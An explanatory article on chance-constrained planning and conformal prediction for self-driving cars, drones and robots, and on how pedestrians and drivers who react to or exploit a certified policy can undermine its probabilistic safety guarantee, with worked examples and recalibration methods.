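# Probabilistic safety guarantees when other agents act strategically

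## What a probabilistic safety guarantee promises

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a proof or statistical argument that the probability of a system causing harm is at most a stated value, given stated assumptions about the sources of uncertainty. Engineers write such guarantees for machines that move through places nobody can fully predict, such as self-driving cars, drones and spacecraft docking with a station. The uncertainty may come from wind, worn brakes, blurred camera images or nearby people, who may also change their behaviour once they know how the machine behaves. The mathematics goes back to 1959, when Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced a form of optimisation in which some constraints need to hold only with a chosen probability.

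A probabilistic safety guarantee accepts some probability of harm because that probability often can't be reduced to zero. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small automated aircraft that carries passengers across Massachusetts, around a storm and a no-fly zone. The shortest route runs along the edge of the storm, where a slight gust would push the aircraft in. Flying farther from the storm lowers the risk but lengthens the flight, and there is nearly always some small probability of a gust large enough to push the aircraft in anyway. The passengers therefore limit the chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone to 0.001%.

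### The chance constraint

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. A car's policy might include approaching crossings at 40 km/h and braking hard when the camera detects someone stepping off the kerb. The state of the system is a list of everything that matters at one moment. For the car, these are the positions, speeds and headings of the car and of whoever is near it. The safe set is the set of all possible states that don't count as harm.

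A chance constraint is a requirement that a bad event occur with at most a stated probability. If the bad event is leaving the safe set, the constraint reads

P(harm) ≤ α,

where α is the limit that the designer or a regulator picks. Equivalently, the system must stay inside the safe set with probability at least 1 − α. A parked car meets any such constraint, so the planner also needs a reason to move. Usually it searches for the fastest or cheapest policy among those that satisfy the constraint. Sometimes progress, meaning getting the task done, goes into the constraint itself, and the system must both avoid harm and reach its goal with probability at least 1 − α.

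One could instead give collisions a large negative score and let the planner weigh them against travel time. Ono and colleagues point out that this doesn't limit how often collisions happen, because a large enough time saving can still outweigh a small increase in risk. A chance constraint rules out any plan whose collision probability exceeds α, however much time it saves.

A safety guarantee depends on the period it covers as well as the probability it allows. If the limit on the chance of failure is 0.1% at each time step, the chance of at least one failure over a hundred-step trip can be as high as 10%. Designers who care about the whole trip therefore use a joint constraint, which limits the chance of any failure during the trip.

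### Assuming a distribution and widening the margin

The older way to meet a chance constraint is to assume a probability distribution for the noise and compute how much room it calls for. With Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, the answer is exact for a single linear constraint, such as staying on one side of a line. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, give the standard result, which in its simplest form is

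margin = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the line, and Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the number of standard deviations below which a share 1 − α of the bell curve lies. Suppose a car's sideways position has a standard deviation of half a metre. With a 5% limit, the planned path must stay 1.64 standard deviations, or 0.82 metres, from the line. At 0.1% the multiplier is 3.09 and the margin is 1.55 metres. The margin less than doubles when the risk is cut by a factor of fifty, because the bell curve has thin tails. If the designer knows only the mean and the variance and does not assume a bell curve, a general inequality replaces the formula, and the multiplier at 0.1% rises to about 32.

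For a joint constraint, the exact calculation is usually intractable, so planners use Boole's inequality, under which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. They divide α into shares, one for each step, and compute a margin for each share. Ten equal shares of 0.1% are 0.01% each, which raises the multiplier to 3.72 and the margin in the example to 1.86 metres. Equal shares waste some of the permitted risk on open road where nothing is near. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg therefore let the planner choose the shares while it plans, so that it can allocate more risk where the path is tight.

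### Calibrating on past errors

Nobody has a trustworthy formula for the errors of a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will walk. Conformal prediction avoids the need for one. It turns past prediction errors into a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the theory in a 2005 book; the simpler version that most engineers use, split conformal prediction, first appeared in a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure in four steps, which amount to this:

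1. Fit a predictor on one part of the data, then leave it alone.
2. Run it on N held-out cases that played no part in the fitting, and record the size of the error in each.
3. Sort the N errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. For a new case, make a prediction and draw the region of all outcomes that lie within q of it.

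The new outcome then falls inside the region with probability at least 1 − α. The share of cases in which this happens is the coverage. The result requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It also holds for a bad predictor, whose large errors produce a large q and a region too wide to be of much use.

A small example shows where the N+1 comes from. Suppose a predictor has forecast the paths of nine pedestrians, and its errors in metres, sorted, were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9. The designer wants 80% coverage, so α is 20%, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and q is the eighth error, 1.1 metres. If nothing distinguishes a tenth pedestrian from the other nine, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted together. It is at most 1.1 metres exactly when it takes one of the first eight places, which has probability 8/10.

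The condition in that argument, that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, is called exchangeability. A set of cases is exchangeable if every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely, so the new case could have been any of the old ones. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed set of records are too, although they are not independent. Exchangeability is the only assumption the method makes about the data, and it is weaker than assuming that they follow a bell curve.

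Strict limits on the probability of failure require a lot of data. With the same nine pedestrians, 90% coverage uses the ninth-smallest error, 1.9 metres. 95% coverage would need a tenth error, so the method returns an infinite region. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that avoiding this takes at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases, where α is the allowed probability of failure. For a limit of 0.1%, that is 999 cases.

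*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to turn a prediction region into a rule for the car when the pedestrian's path does not depend on what the car does. The car must stay at least a distance b from the pedestrian at every moment. For each past pedestrian, the recorded error is the largest distance at any moment between the predicted path and the real one. The next pedestrian's predicted path is then surrounded by a tube of radius q, and the real path stays inside it throughout with probability at least 1 − α. So the planner keeps the car at least b + q away from the predicted path. If b is one metre and q is the 1.1 metres from the small example, the planner leaves at least 2.1 metres. Because each past pedestrian contributes a single error for the whole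 walk, there is no need to divide α among the time steps.

The same method works when the uncertainty is about the machine itself. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) simulated a small drone whose planner relied on an imperfect learned model of how the drone flies. They measured how far the drone strayed from its planned path in 100 calibration problems, each with five randomly placed obstacles, then shrank the free space and the goal region by the resulting q. On new problems with a 90% target, every plan the planner returned took the drone to its goal without a collision. Without the shrinkage, planning on the same problems succeeded about 55% of the time. At higher targets, the planner more often failed to find a plan, and the success rates exclude those problems.

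### What the percentage is a percentage of

The two methods calculate a failure probability of "at most 0.1%" over different sets of possibilities. The Gaussian calculation takes the starting point and the plan as given, and its probability covers the gusts, bumps and sensor errors that might follow. With conformal prediction, the probability covers a whole population of cases. Natraj and colleagues stress that their guarantee does not apply to each task separately. A drone could fail far more often than 0.1% of the time in one awkward arrangement of obstacles, as long as the average over all arrangements stays within that limit.

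The calibration data are also a draw from that population, and the probability averages over this draw too. Lindemann and colleagues give the example of a robot controller whose guarantee holds on average over all runs, including the calibration runs, but not for an individual run. Suppose an engineer collects 999 cases and, with α at 0.1%, takes the largest error as q. The resulting region has a fixed miss rate that depends on which 999 cases were drawn. If errors never tie, this rate averages exactly 0.1% over all possible calibration sets, but about 37% of those sets give a region that misses more often than that. An engineer who wants assurance about the one set in hand can ask for a second probability, such as 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%. Taking the largest error from 3,000 cases as q is enough to give that confidence.

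### A car and a pedestrian

In an invented example, a self-driving car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. The car's makers require that it hit the pedestrian in at most 0.1% of such encounters, so α = 0.001.

They have recorded a large number of encounters in which the car followed the policy they mean to sell. In 2% of them the pedestrian stepped out at a short gap, so close in front of the car that only hard braking could prevent a collision. When that happened, the car failed to stop in time in 2% of cases, because of a wet road, say, or a late detection. The other 98% of pedestrians waited or crossed with plenty of room, and the car hit none of them. The risk for each encounter is therefore

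P(hit) = P(steps out at a short gap) × P(car fails to stop, given a short gap)
= 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

In 100,000 encounters, about 2,000 pedestrians would step out when the gap was short, and the car would hit 40 of them. The constraint allows 100 collisions, so the car satisfies it, assuming that encounters after the car goes on sale are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

This calculation treats both factors as frequencies that the makers counted and projected forward. One describes the tyres, brakes and cameras, and the other describes what people do when they see the car coming.

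### Best response, equilibrium and leader-follower play

Game theory is the study of agents whose best choices depend on one another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry introduces the subject with a traveller who has to cross a river. One bridge carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and another carries a 20% chance of death from cobras. The traveller can study the rocks and the snakes and compare the odds. If the traveller is a fugitive with an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank, those odds are no longer enough to choose a bridge, because the pursuer is trying to work out which one the fugitive will choose.

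A small game from *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) is enough to define the terms. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. The column player's best response to Up is Left, which gives a payoff of 1, while Right gives 0. The column player's best response to Down is Right. The row player does better with Up whichever column the other player picks.

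An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own. In this game, the only equilibrium is Up and Left, which gives each player 1. Other games have several equilibria. For example, two players might each get 10 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Both matching choices are then equilibria, even though both players prefer the first.

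In leader-follower play, which economists name after Heinrich von Stackelberg, one agent makes an irreversible first move, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. Fixing a policy in advance so that others must respond to it is called commitment, and it can benefit the leader. If the row player commits to Down, the column player answers with Right, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1. Merely announcing Down would not work, because the column player can foresee that once they settled on Right, the row player would want to switch to Up and get 3. Conitzer adds that a leader can also commit to playing each move with a set probability. If the row player is bound to play Down slightly more than half the time and Up otherwise, the column player still answers with Right, and the row player gets almost 2.5 on average.

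A car maker that certifies one policy and installs it in every vehicle has made a commitment in this sense, because the software is the same at every crossing, no matter who is at the kerb.

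## How noise, reaction, strategy and malice differ

In the crossing example, the makers' 0.04% figure rests partly on a count of how often people stepped out at a short gap. Whether that count still holds after the car goes on sale depends on why people move as they do. Some of what happens on a road has nothing to do with the car, and some is a reaction to it. People who know how the car behaves may also plan around it, and a few would like it to fail.

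### Four sources of uncertainty

Noise is variation that doesn't depend on what the car does. A gust that pushes a van half a metre towards the next lane would do so whether or not the car was alongside. Noise doesn't violate the guarantee's assumptions as long as the weather and roads after certification resemble those in the records. If the makers tested only in summer, the guarantee may be wrong in January, but the car's policy doesn't cause that error.

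A reactive agent is one whose behaviour depends on what the certified system does, whether or not it has aims of its own. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) lists a finding from crossing experiments that people are more likely to start crossing when a car stops farther from the crosswalk, because they take the distance as a sign that it is giving way. Such reactions break the assumption that records made under one policy describe what happens under another. Suppose the makers record encounters with a car that stops two metres short of the crossing, then sell one that stops six metres short. The recorded pedestrians are not exchangeable with the ones the new car will meet. If the makers instead record with the policy they sell, the data already include the reactions, so reaction alone does not break exchangeability.

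A strategic agent uses what it knows about another agent's policy to serve its own aims. For example, a driver who commutes alongside robotaxis might notice that they always brake for a merging car, and start pulling in ahead of them at gaps that would feel too tight in front of a person. This breaks the assumption that drivers will keep behaving the same way towards the robotaxis as long as the software stays the same. The driver still doesn't want a crash, which limits how small a gap they will take.

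An adversary is a strategic agent that gains when the other agent fails. In Denver in 2026, a man repeatedly pulled up in front of Waymo robotaxis, surrounded them with traffic cones and threw eggs at them. The cars treat cones as marking ground they must not enter (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*), so they stayed where they were. The man had done this more than 30 times by late November, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Nobody has established his motive, although the registered owner of his car is a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor.

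Malice breaks the assumption that cases are drawn at random from a population. The certified probability is an average over encounters. A ring of cones is so rare in ordinary traffic that it hardly affects that average, but a malicious person with enough cones can create one at will.

### The argument in steps

The case against relying on the certified number runs as follows:

1. The makers compute the guarantee under one distribution of other people's behaviour.
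2. That distribution depends on the car's policy.
3. Other people learn the policy and gain by adjusting to it.
4. So the certified probability need not hold after the car goes on sale.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to cause trouble whenever the makers change the policy after collecting their data. Adding a safety margin is such a change. Engineers calibrate the margin on data from a car driving without it, so once they install it, the people nearby respond to a more cautious car than the one in the records. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift.

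Premise 3 matters when the policy stays fixed, as in the crossing example, where the number can become inaccurate only if people start behaving differently towards the same car.

### Whether the guarantee assumes one distribution

Premise 1 is true of the standard methods, and in some planners the assumption is explicit. *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Li, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents a chance-constrained planner for a self-driving car. In the planner's model, each surrounding vehicle picks its next manoeuvre, such as a lane change, with probabilities that depend only on its current manoeuvre. The model then adds Gaussian noise to the vehicle's motion, drawn independently for each vehicle at each moment. A driver in this model is therefore equally likely to change lanes whether the self-driving car slows down or speeds up.

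Conformal prediction makes the assumption by treating the data as exchangeable, though some variants relax it. Lindemann and colleagues describe robust conformal prediction, which widens the prediction region enough for its coverage guarantee to hold under every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. For those methods, premise 1 becomes a claim about a set of distributions, and the dispute is then about whether people's behaviour will stay within that set.

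### Whether behaviour depends on the policy

If the policy affects what others do, drivers should treat robotaxis differently from human-driven cars in the same traffic. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for such a difference in 25,906 short driving scenes recorded by Waymo. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of other vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the others. Most of the difference remained when they compared only cut-ins at similar speeds.

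They add that engineers usually base safety margins on the gaps human drivers leave one another, and they recommend at least two metres of extra room. But the result is weaker evidence of added danger than the medians suggest. Waymo cars follow at a longer distance, which may itself change the gaps available. Gaps under five metres, the most dangerous kind, were also rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1% against 14.4%. A chance constraint with a limit of 0.1% concerns extreme cases, and a shift in the median is little evidence about those.

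The main objection to premise 2 comes from Lindemann and colleagues' survey of conformal methods for control. They accept that a car can influence the people around it, and write a pedestrian's next position as the sum of two terms:

next position = f(own state, noise) + g(own state, car's state).

The function f describes what the pedestrian would have done anyway, and g describes how the car changes that behavior. Lindemann and colleagues argue that g is usually small when the planner keeps conservative margins. A car that gives people plenty of room drives in a socially acceptable way and doesn't alter where they walk, so they don't expect the guarantee to degrade dramatically. If it does degrade, they cite a bound that keeps coverage at or above 1 − α − α̃, where the penalty α̃ grows with the difference between the calibrated distribution and the real one.

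One simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues supports the objection. They flew a drone among five others and compared four ways of setting its margin, three of which did not properly account for how the others would respond. The drone avoided collisions in every test run under all four. The researchers think this is because the other drones had all learned to fly in a group where everyone avoided collisions, so changing one drone's margin hardly affected the rest. But in their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, coverage collapsed when they did not account for such responses.

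Whether a change in behaviour is small enough depends on the risk limit α. Suppose the car's caution raises the share of pedestrians who step out at a short gap from 2% to 3%. The old and new distributions then differ by one percentage point. Without further information, we know only that the probability of any event has risen by at most one point. Added to the certified 0.04%, that allows a risk of up to 1.04%, about ten times the limit. The real risk would be 0.06%, but calculating it requires knowing which behaviour changed and what it leads to.

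People step into the road sooner when a car stops farther back. This finding is evidence against the objection's additional assumption that caution doesn't change how people behave. Also, g depends only on the positions and speeds in the present encounter, not on what a pedestrian learned about these cars earlier, so even a very small g does not rebut premise 3.

### Whether people learn, and whether they gain

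In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) studied how people's responses to an automated car changed over 50 crossings in a walk-in simulator. Participants were told that the car was giving way when its pulsing band of light was lit. This was true for 36 trials, and people gradually entered the road a little sooner. On trial 37 the band lit up but the car kept going at 48 km/h. The researchers had excluded seven of the 60 participants because they repeatedly walked out in front of cars that weren't yielding. Of the other 53, 19 were on the road when the car passed.

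In the twelve ordinary trials that followed, people entered the road later than before the failure. When the light was wrong again on trial 50, only 5 of the 53 were on the road. The same people responded differently to the same event because of what they had learned in between. Participants could not be injured in the simulator and had learned from the instructions to trust the light, so the proportions may not carry over to a street.

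Habits formed around human drivers may be a poor guide to how people treat automated cars. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people crossed a four-lane road among automated cars. Their past behavior as pedestrians, including violations and lapses, did not significantly predict how they behaved in the experiment. The study concludes that experience with the automated cars during the experiment mattered more. The lack of a correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it counts against calibrating models of pedestrians on people who have met only human drivers.

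A model can treat people's movements as random and still let people react. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, for a robot that has to get past pedestrians. Each person's next movement is a random draw, with odds that depend on where everyone, including the robot, has been since the encounter began. If the robot slows down, the odds of people's later movements change.

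They choose the robot's safety margin using conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits the average size of an error instead of the share of misses. They simulate many encounters between the model people and a robot running an ordinary policy. At each step they compare how safe the situation was according to the robot's predictions with how safe it actually was, and compute the margin needed to cover the difference. A small neural network then learns to choose a margin based on the current situation.

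Such a model captures reactions within an encounter but not learning between encounters, because its history restarts with each one. Suppose two people have walked the same path for the past three seconds, but one has never seen the robot, while the other has passed it every morning for a year and knows that it always gives way. The model assigns both the same odds of cutting in front of the robot. If regular passers-by start cutting in more often, those odds become wrong, but the margin computed from them stays the same.

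The history could include each person's earlier encounters with the robot, but somebody would have to record who had met it and how often. Gonzales and colleagues trained their crowd model on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. They acknowledge that the method will perform worse if behaviour after deployment differs from the calibration data.

Premise 3 says both that people learn and that they gain by adjusting. A pedestrian who is confident that the car will stop doesn't have to wait at the kerb, so there is at least a motive. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps in front of Waymo cars. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car that they know will yield. Others may have recalibrated without thinking about it, because the car brakes so reliably that a smaller gap really is less risky. The recordings can't show intent, and they can't show learning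 because they don't follow individual drivers over time.

Both explanations affect the guarantee in the same way, because the distribution has changed in either case. The conclusion in step 4 would therefore hold even if people gained nothing by adjusting. The gain matters for predicting what happens next, because people who profit from smaller gaps have a reason to keep trying them.

### The crossing after people have learned

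Suppose the car from the crossing example has been on sale for a year. Pedestrians have learned that it brakes, and 20% of them now step out at a short gap, up from 2%. The tyres, brakes and cameras are as good as they were, so the car still fails to stop in 2% of those cases. The risk for each encounter is now

P(hit) = 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

This is four times the limit. The risk is 0.02 × s, where s is the share of pedestrians who step out at a short gap, so it exceeds 0.1% when s is above 5%. The table gives the result for several values of s.

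| Share stepping out at a short gap | Risk per encounter | People hit in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 2% (as certified) | 0.04% | 40 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 400 |

In the top row, people instead become more careful. News of a crash might have this effect, much as one failure of the light made participants in the simulator hang back. The car then hits a quarter as many people as its makers predicted, so the certified number is wrong here too, but the error is harmless.

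The calculation keeps the car's failure rate at 2%, but that rate might change too. People who step out on purpose don't want to be hit, so they may choose gaps at which the car can usually stop. Suppose the car fails to stop for only 0.5% of the 18% who have started stepping out on purpose, and for 2% of the 2% who always did. The risk is then 0.18 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0013, or 0.13%, which is still over the limit but far below 0.4%. If the newcomers overestimate the brakes, the risk could be higher than 0.4%. Recomputing the risk therefore requires the new failure rates as well as the number of people who have changed their behaviour.

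### Losing coverage, safety or progress

A guarantee built on prediction regions can fail in more than one way. Coverage fails when the true outcome falls outside the region more often than promised. Safety fails when harm occurs more often than α allows. Progress fails when the machine doesn't complete its task, whether or not it hurts anyone. A car that stays clear of the whole region can collide only if the region misses the true outcome, but a miss doesn't always lead to a collision. For example, a pedestrian who jumps back from the car may end up outside the region but safer.

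Binny and Dixit's simulations show that these failures can occur separately. In each, they calibrated a prediction region once, on vehicles that drove without any margin for uncertainty, and then gave the region to a planner that avoided it. With two vehicles, they allowed the region to miss 15% of the time. Coverage and safety both held, with a miss rate of 0.3% and no collisions in 200 test runs. But progress suffered, as the vehicle failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds in 9.5% of the runs, which the researchers attributed to deadlocks.

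When three vehicles all used such regions, the region missed 40.4% of the time against a target of 10%, but the collision rate was only 2.33%. The same calibration method produced a region that was too wide in one experiment and too narrow in the other, so one can't assume that other agents' responses always push the error in the same direction.

A wide safety margin can keep a robot from reaching its goal. When Gonzales and colleagues' robot met one person head-on, a fixed margin prevented every collision in 100 runs, but the robot reached its goal in only 14. With a margin that adapted to the situation, it reached the goal in 78 and collided in 2. In crowds, the adaptive version collided in 3% of runs. Its rate of safety-constraint violations was 53.2%, though most violations did not end in a collision, and the researchers concede that it missed its 99% safety target.

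Riders notice delays even when nothing dangerous happens. One participant in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the car "keeps letting others go" and advised against taking it when in a hurry. The man in Denver exploited the same kind of caution. A robotaxi boxed in by cones satisfies a constraint that limits only collisions, but violates one that also requires it to arrive.

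## Recalibrating as other agents respond

When people change how they behave around a car, its makers can collect new data and compute a new safety margin. But the new margin changes how the car drives, and people may respond by changing their behaviour again, which could change how large the margin needs to be.

### The circle between margin and behaviour

Suppose that pedestrians step aside when a car passes close to them, and that the car's predictor ignores this. The less room the car leaves, the farther people end up from where the predictor expected them. If the car drives with a margin of r metres, say the margin it needs for 90% coverage is

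needed margin = 1 − 0.25r.

The makers begin with a cautious margin of 2 metres. They find from their records that 0.5 metres would have been enough, so they cut the margin to that. The car now passes closer, people step aside more, and the needed margin rises to 0.875 metres. Until the makers measure again, the prediction regions miss people more often than they should. The next margins are 0.875 and 0.78 metres, and later ones approach 0.8. A car with a margin of 0.8 metres also needs 0.8 metres, so 0.8 is a fixed point, a value that measuring again doesn't change.

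If people respond more strongly, the sequence may never settle. Suppose the needed margin is 2 − 1.5r. The fixed point is still 0.8, but makers who start at 1 metre go to 0.5, then 1.25, then 0.125. The swings grow because each metre of change in the margin changes the needed margin by 1.5 metres.

The circle arises only when the distribution is policy-dependent, meaning that others' behaviour changes when the car's policy does. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes that have an outside cause, such as heavier traffic. Its planner observes the traffic density, generates artificial trajectories to match it, calibrates on those, and widens the prediction region to allow for flaws in the artificial data. The framework assumes that the car's margin doesn't affect the traffic density, so using the new margin doesn't make the calibration out of date.

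### Performative prediction

The fixed-point approach comes from machine learning. In the 2020 paper "Performative Prediction", Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt studied predictions that influence the outcomes they forecast. For example, a bank's estimate of default risk affects who gets a loan, and the loan affects whether the borrower gets into financial trouble. Applicants may also change how they use their credit cards to look more creditworthy.

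Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that arise when people respond to it, so retraining on those data gives the same model. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions, including that people's responses are not too strong.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, judged by the losses their users experience after deployment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that simple retraining may not converge at all. For a car, the stable margin might be so wide that the car hardly gets anywhere, because its caution encourages people to wander in front of it. People might move more predictably under a different policy, but repeated recalibration doesn't search for one.

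The amount of data needed depends on how strongly people respond. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, measure this strength by L, an upper bound on how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. When L is below 1, the data needed to keep coverage within a given distance of its target grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, this requires about 4 times as many cases at L = 0.5, 11 times as many at 0.7 and 100 times as many at 0.9.

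When L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee coverage at the stable point in every environment, unless its prediction regions rule nothing out. The proof uses two environments in which a forecaster announces the probability of an event. In one, the true probability is always slightly higher than the announcement, until it reaches nearly 1. In the other, it is always slightly lower, down to nearly 0. The stable forecast is therefore near 1 in the first environment and near 0 in the second. But at any announcement the two environments differ so little that the forecaster can't tell from a limited sample which one it came from. A region that leaves out either outcome will almost always be wrong at the stable point of one of the environments.

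This result concerns the worst environment with a given L. A particular road with L above 1 might still be manageable if the makers know something else about how people there respond.

### Enlarging the margin before each deployment

In the invented example, the makers lost coverage as soon as they cut the margin from 2 metres to 0.5. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues developed a method that prevents this by allowing for people's response before each new margin goes into use. It works in rounds:

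1. Start with a margin so wide that the car is safe with the required probability. The method assumes that the makers can find one.
2. Drive with this margin for a set number of encounters, and record the largest prediction error in each.
3. Take a high quantile of these errors, q. This is the margin that the current policy needs.
4. Work out how far the planned change in policy could move other people from the paths they would otherwise have taken.
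5. Add that distance to q, plan with the new margin, and repeat until the margin stops changing.

Step 3 uses a somewhat larger error than ordinary split conformal prediction would. With 1,000 encounters and a 90% target, the ordinary method uses the 901st smallest error, while step 3 uses the 939th. In return, step 3 gives 95% confidence about the particular set of encounters recorded.

Step 4 uses a number κ, called the gain, which has two factors. One limits how much the car's planned steering and acceleration change for each metre of change in the margin. The other limits how far a pedestrian's path can move when the car's controls change. If κ is 0.2, a change of 1 metre in the margin can move a pedestrian's path by at most 20 centimetres. The new margin must therefore satisfy

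r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|.

The new margin appears on both sides because its effect on people depends on how far it is from the old one. The smallest margin that satisfies the requirement is

r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ) if q is at most r_old,
r_new = (q − κ r_old) / (1 − κ) if q is greater than r_old.

Suppose the old margin is 2 metres, κ is 0.2 and the measured errors require only 1 metre. The new margin is (1 + 0.4)/1.2, or about 1.17 metres. Cutting the margin by 0.83 metres could move people by up to 0.17 metres, so the new margin covers that amount plus the required 1 metre. If the errors require 2.5 metres instead, the new margin is (2.5 − 0.4)/0.8, or about 2.63 metres. The makers have to go beyond 2.5 metres because enlarging the margin may also change how people move.

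In the earlier example, where the needed margin is 1 − 0.25r, the gain is 0.25. Starting from 2 metres, the rule reaches the fixed point of 0.8 metres in one step, without the unsafe round at 0.5 metres. One step is enough only because the response in that example is always as strong as the gain allows.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each new policy keeps the probability of harm within α, with 95% confidence, as long as the planner can find a plan that respects the margin. The confidence applies to each round separately, so on average one round in 20 could exceed the limit.

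The update rule requires κ to be below 1. If κ were 1 or more, enlarging the margin by a metre could move people by a metre or more, and the margin might never become large enough to cover their movement. Proving that the margin settles requires κ below 1/3. In the worst case, its distance from the fixed point is multiplied by 2κ/(1 − κ) each round, apart from sampling error. At κ = 0.2 this factor is 0.5, so the distance at least halves. At κ = 1/3 the factor is 1, so the proof no longer guarantees that the distance shrinks.

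The makers also have to know κ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for how strongly the car can affect people's paths, but its result grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. For example, if a small difference can grow by 10% at each time step, it can become about 117 times as large over 50 steps. They therefore suggest estimating κ by trying a range of margins and measuring how much people's paths change, though this somewhat reduces confidence in the guarantee.

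Stricter limits require more encounters per round. With the 0.1% limit from the crossing example, the formula the makers use in step 3 requires about 1.5 million. A tighter statistical bound would reduce that to about 3,000, but the makers would need new encounters every time they changed the margin.

### A simulated pedestrian and simulated drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated car and pedestrian, with a 90% target and 1,000 runs per round. The pedestrian walked in a straight line at a steady speed, apart from a little noise and a push away from the car that weakened with distance. They deliberately left this push out of the predictor. Under the update rule, the margin shrank from a wide starting value to about 0.8 by the fourth round and settled near 0.78. Coverage and safety stayed at their targets.

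Two other methods calibrated once and then kept using the same error estimate, which gave margins of about 0.54. Their coverage fell almost to zero. Another method measured q again in every round but made no allowance for the change in policy. Its coverage also dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds, then recovered as the margin settled.

Coverage fell so far because the push was much the same in every run. Noise alone would give the pedestrian's final position a standard deviation of only about 0.11 in each direction, so a margin that is too small by 0.24 fails on nearly every walk.

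The push always moves the pedestrian away from the car, so the collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the car would have hit anyone. A pedestrian who steps into the road because the car has slowed down would leave the region in the dangerous direction, but the simulation includes no such pedestrians.

In the drone simulation, where no method led to a collision, the update rule improved progress instead. The margin began at 8 metres, but the errors in the first round required only 1.31. With κ at 0.6, the rule reduced the margin to 3.82 metres, and after five updates to about 1.02. The methods that calibrated once kept a margin of 1.31 metres. As the margin shrank under the update rule, the drone's score for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

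The convergence proof requires a gain κ below 1/3, but the gain here is 0.6. At that value, the proof's general bound on the distance from the fixed point triples every round. The margin may have settled anyway because it was shrinking. When the margin shrinks, the proof multiplies the bound by 2κ/(1 + κ) each round, which is 0.75 here, so the bound falls by a quarter.

### Starting without a margin

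Binny and Dixit also recalibrate in rounds, but they begin with no margin for uncertainty. Their proof of convergence depends on how much the calibrated margin changes when people's behaviour shifts, and how much behaviour shifts when the margin changes. If the product of these two quantities is below 1, each round brings the system closer to a single fixed point. They argue that the first quantity is at most 1 under mild assumptions, so in practice the condition limits how strongly people may respond to a change in the margin.

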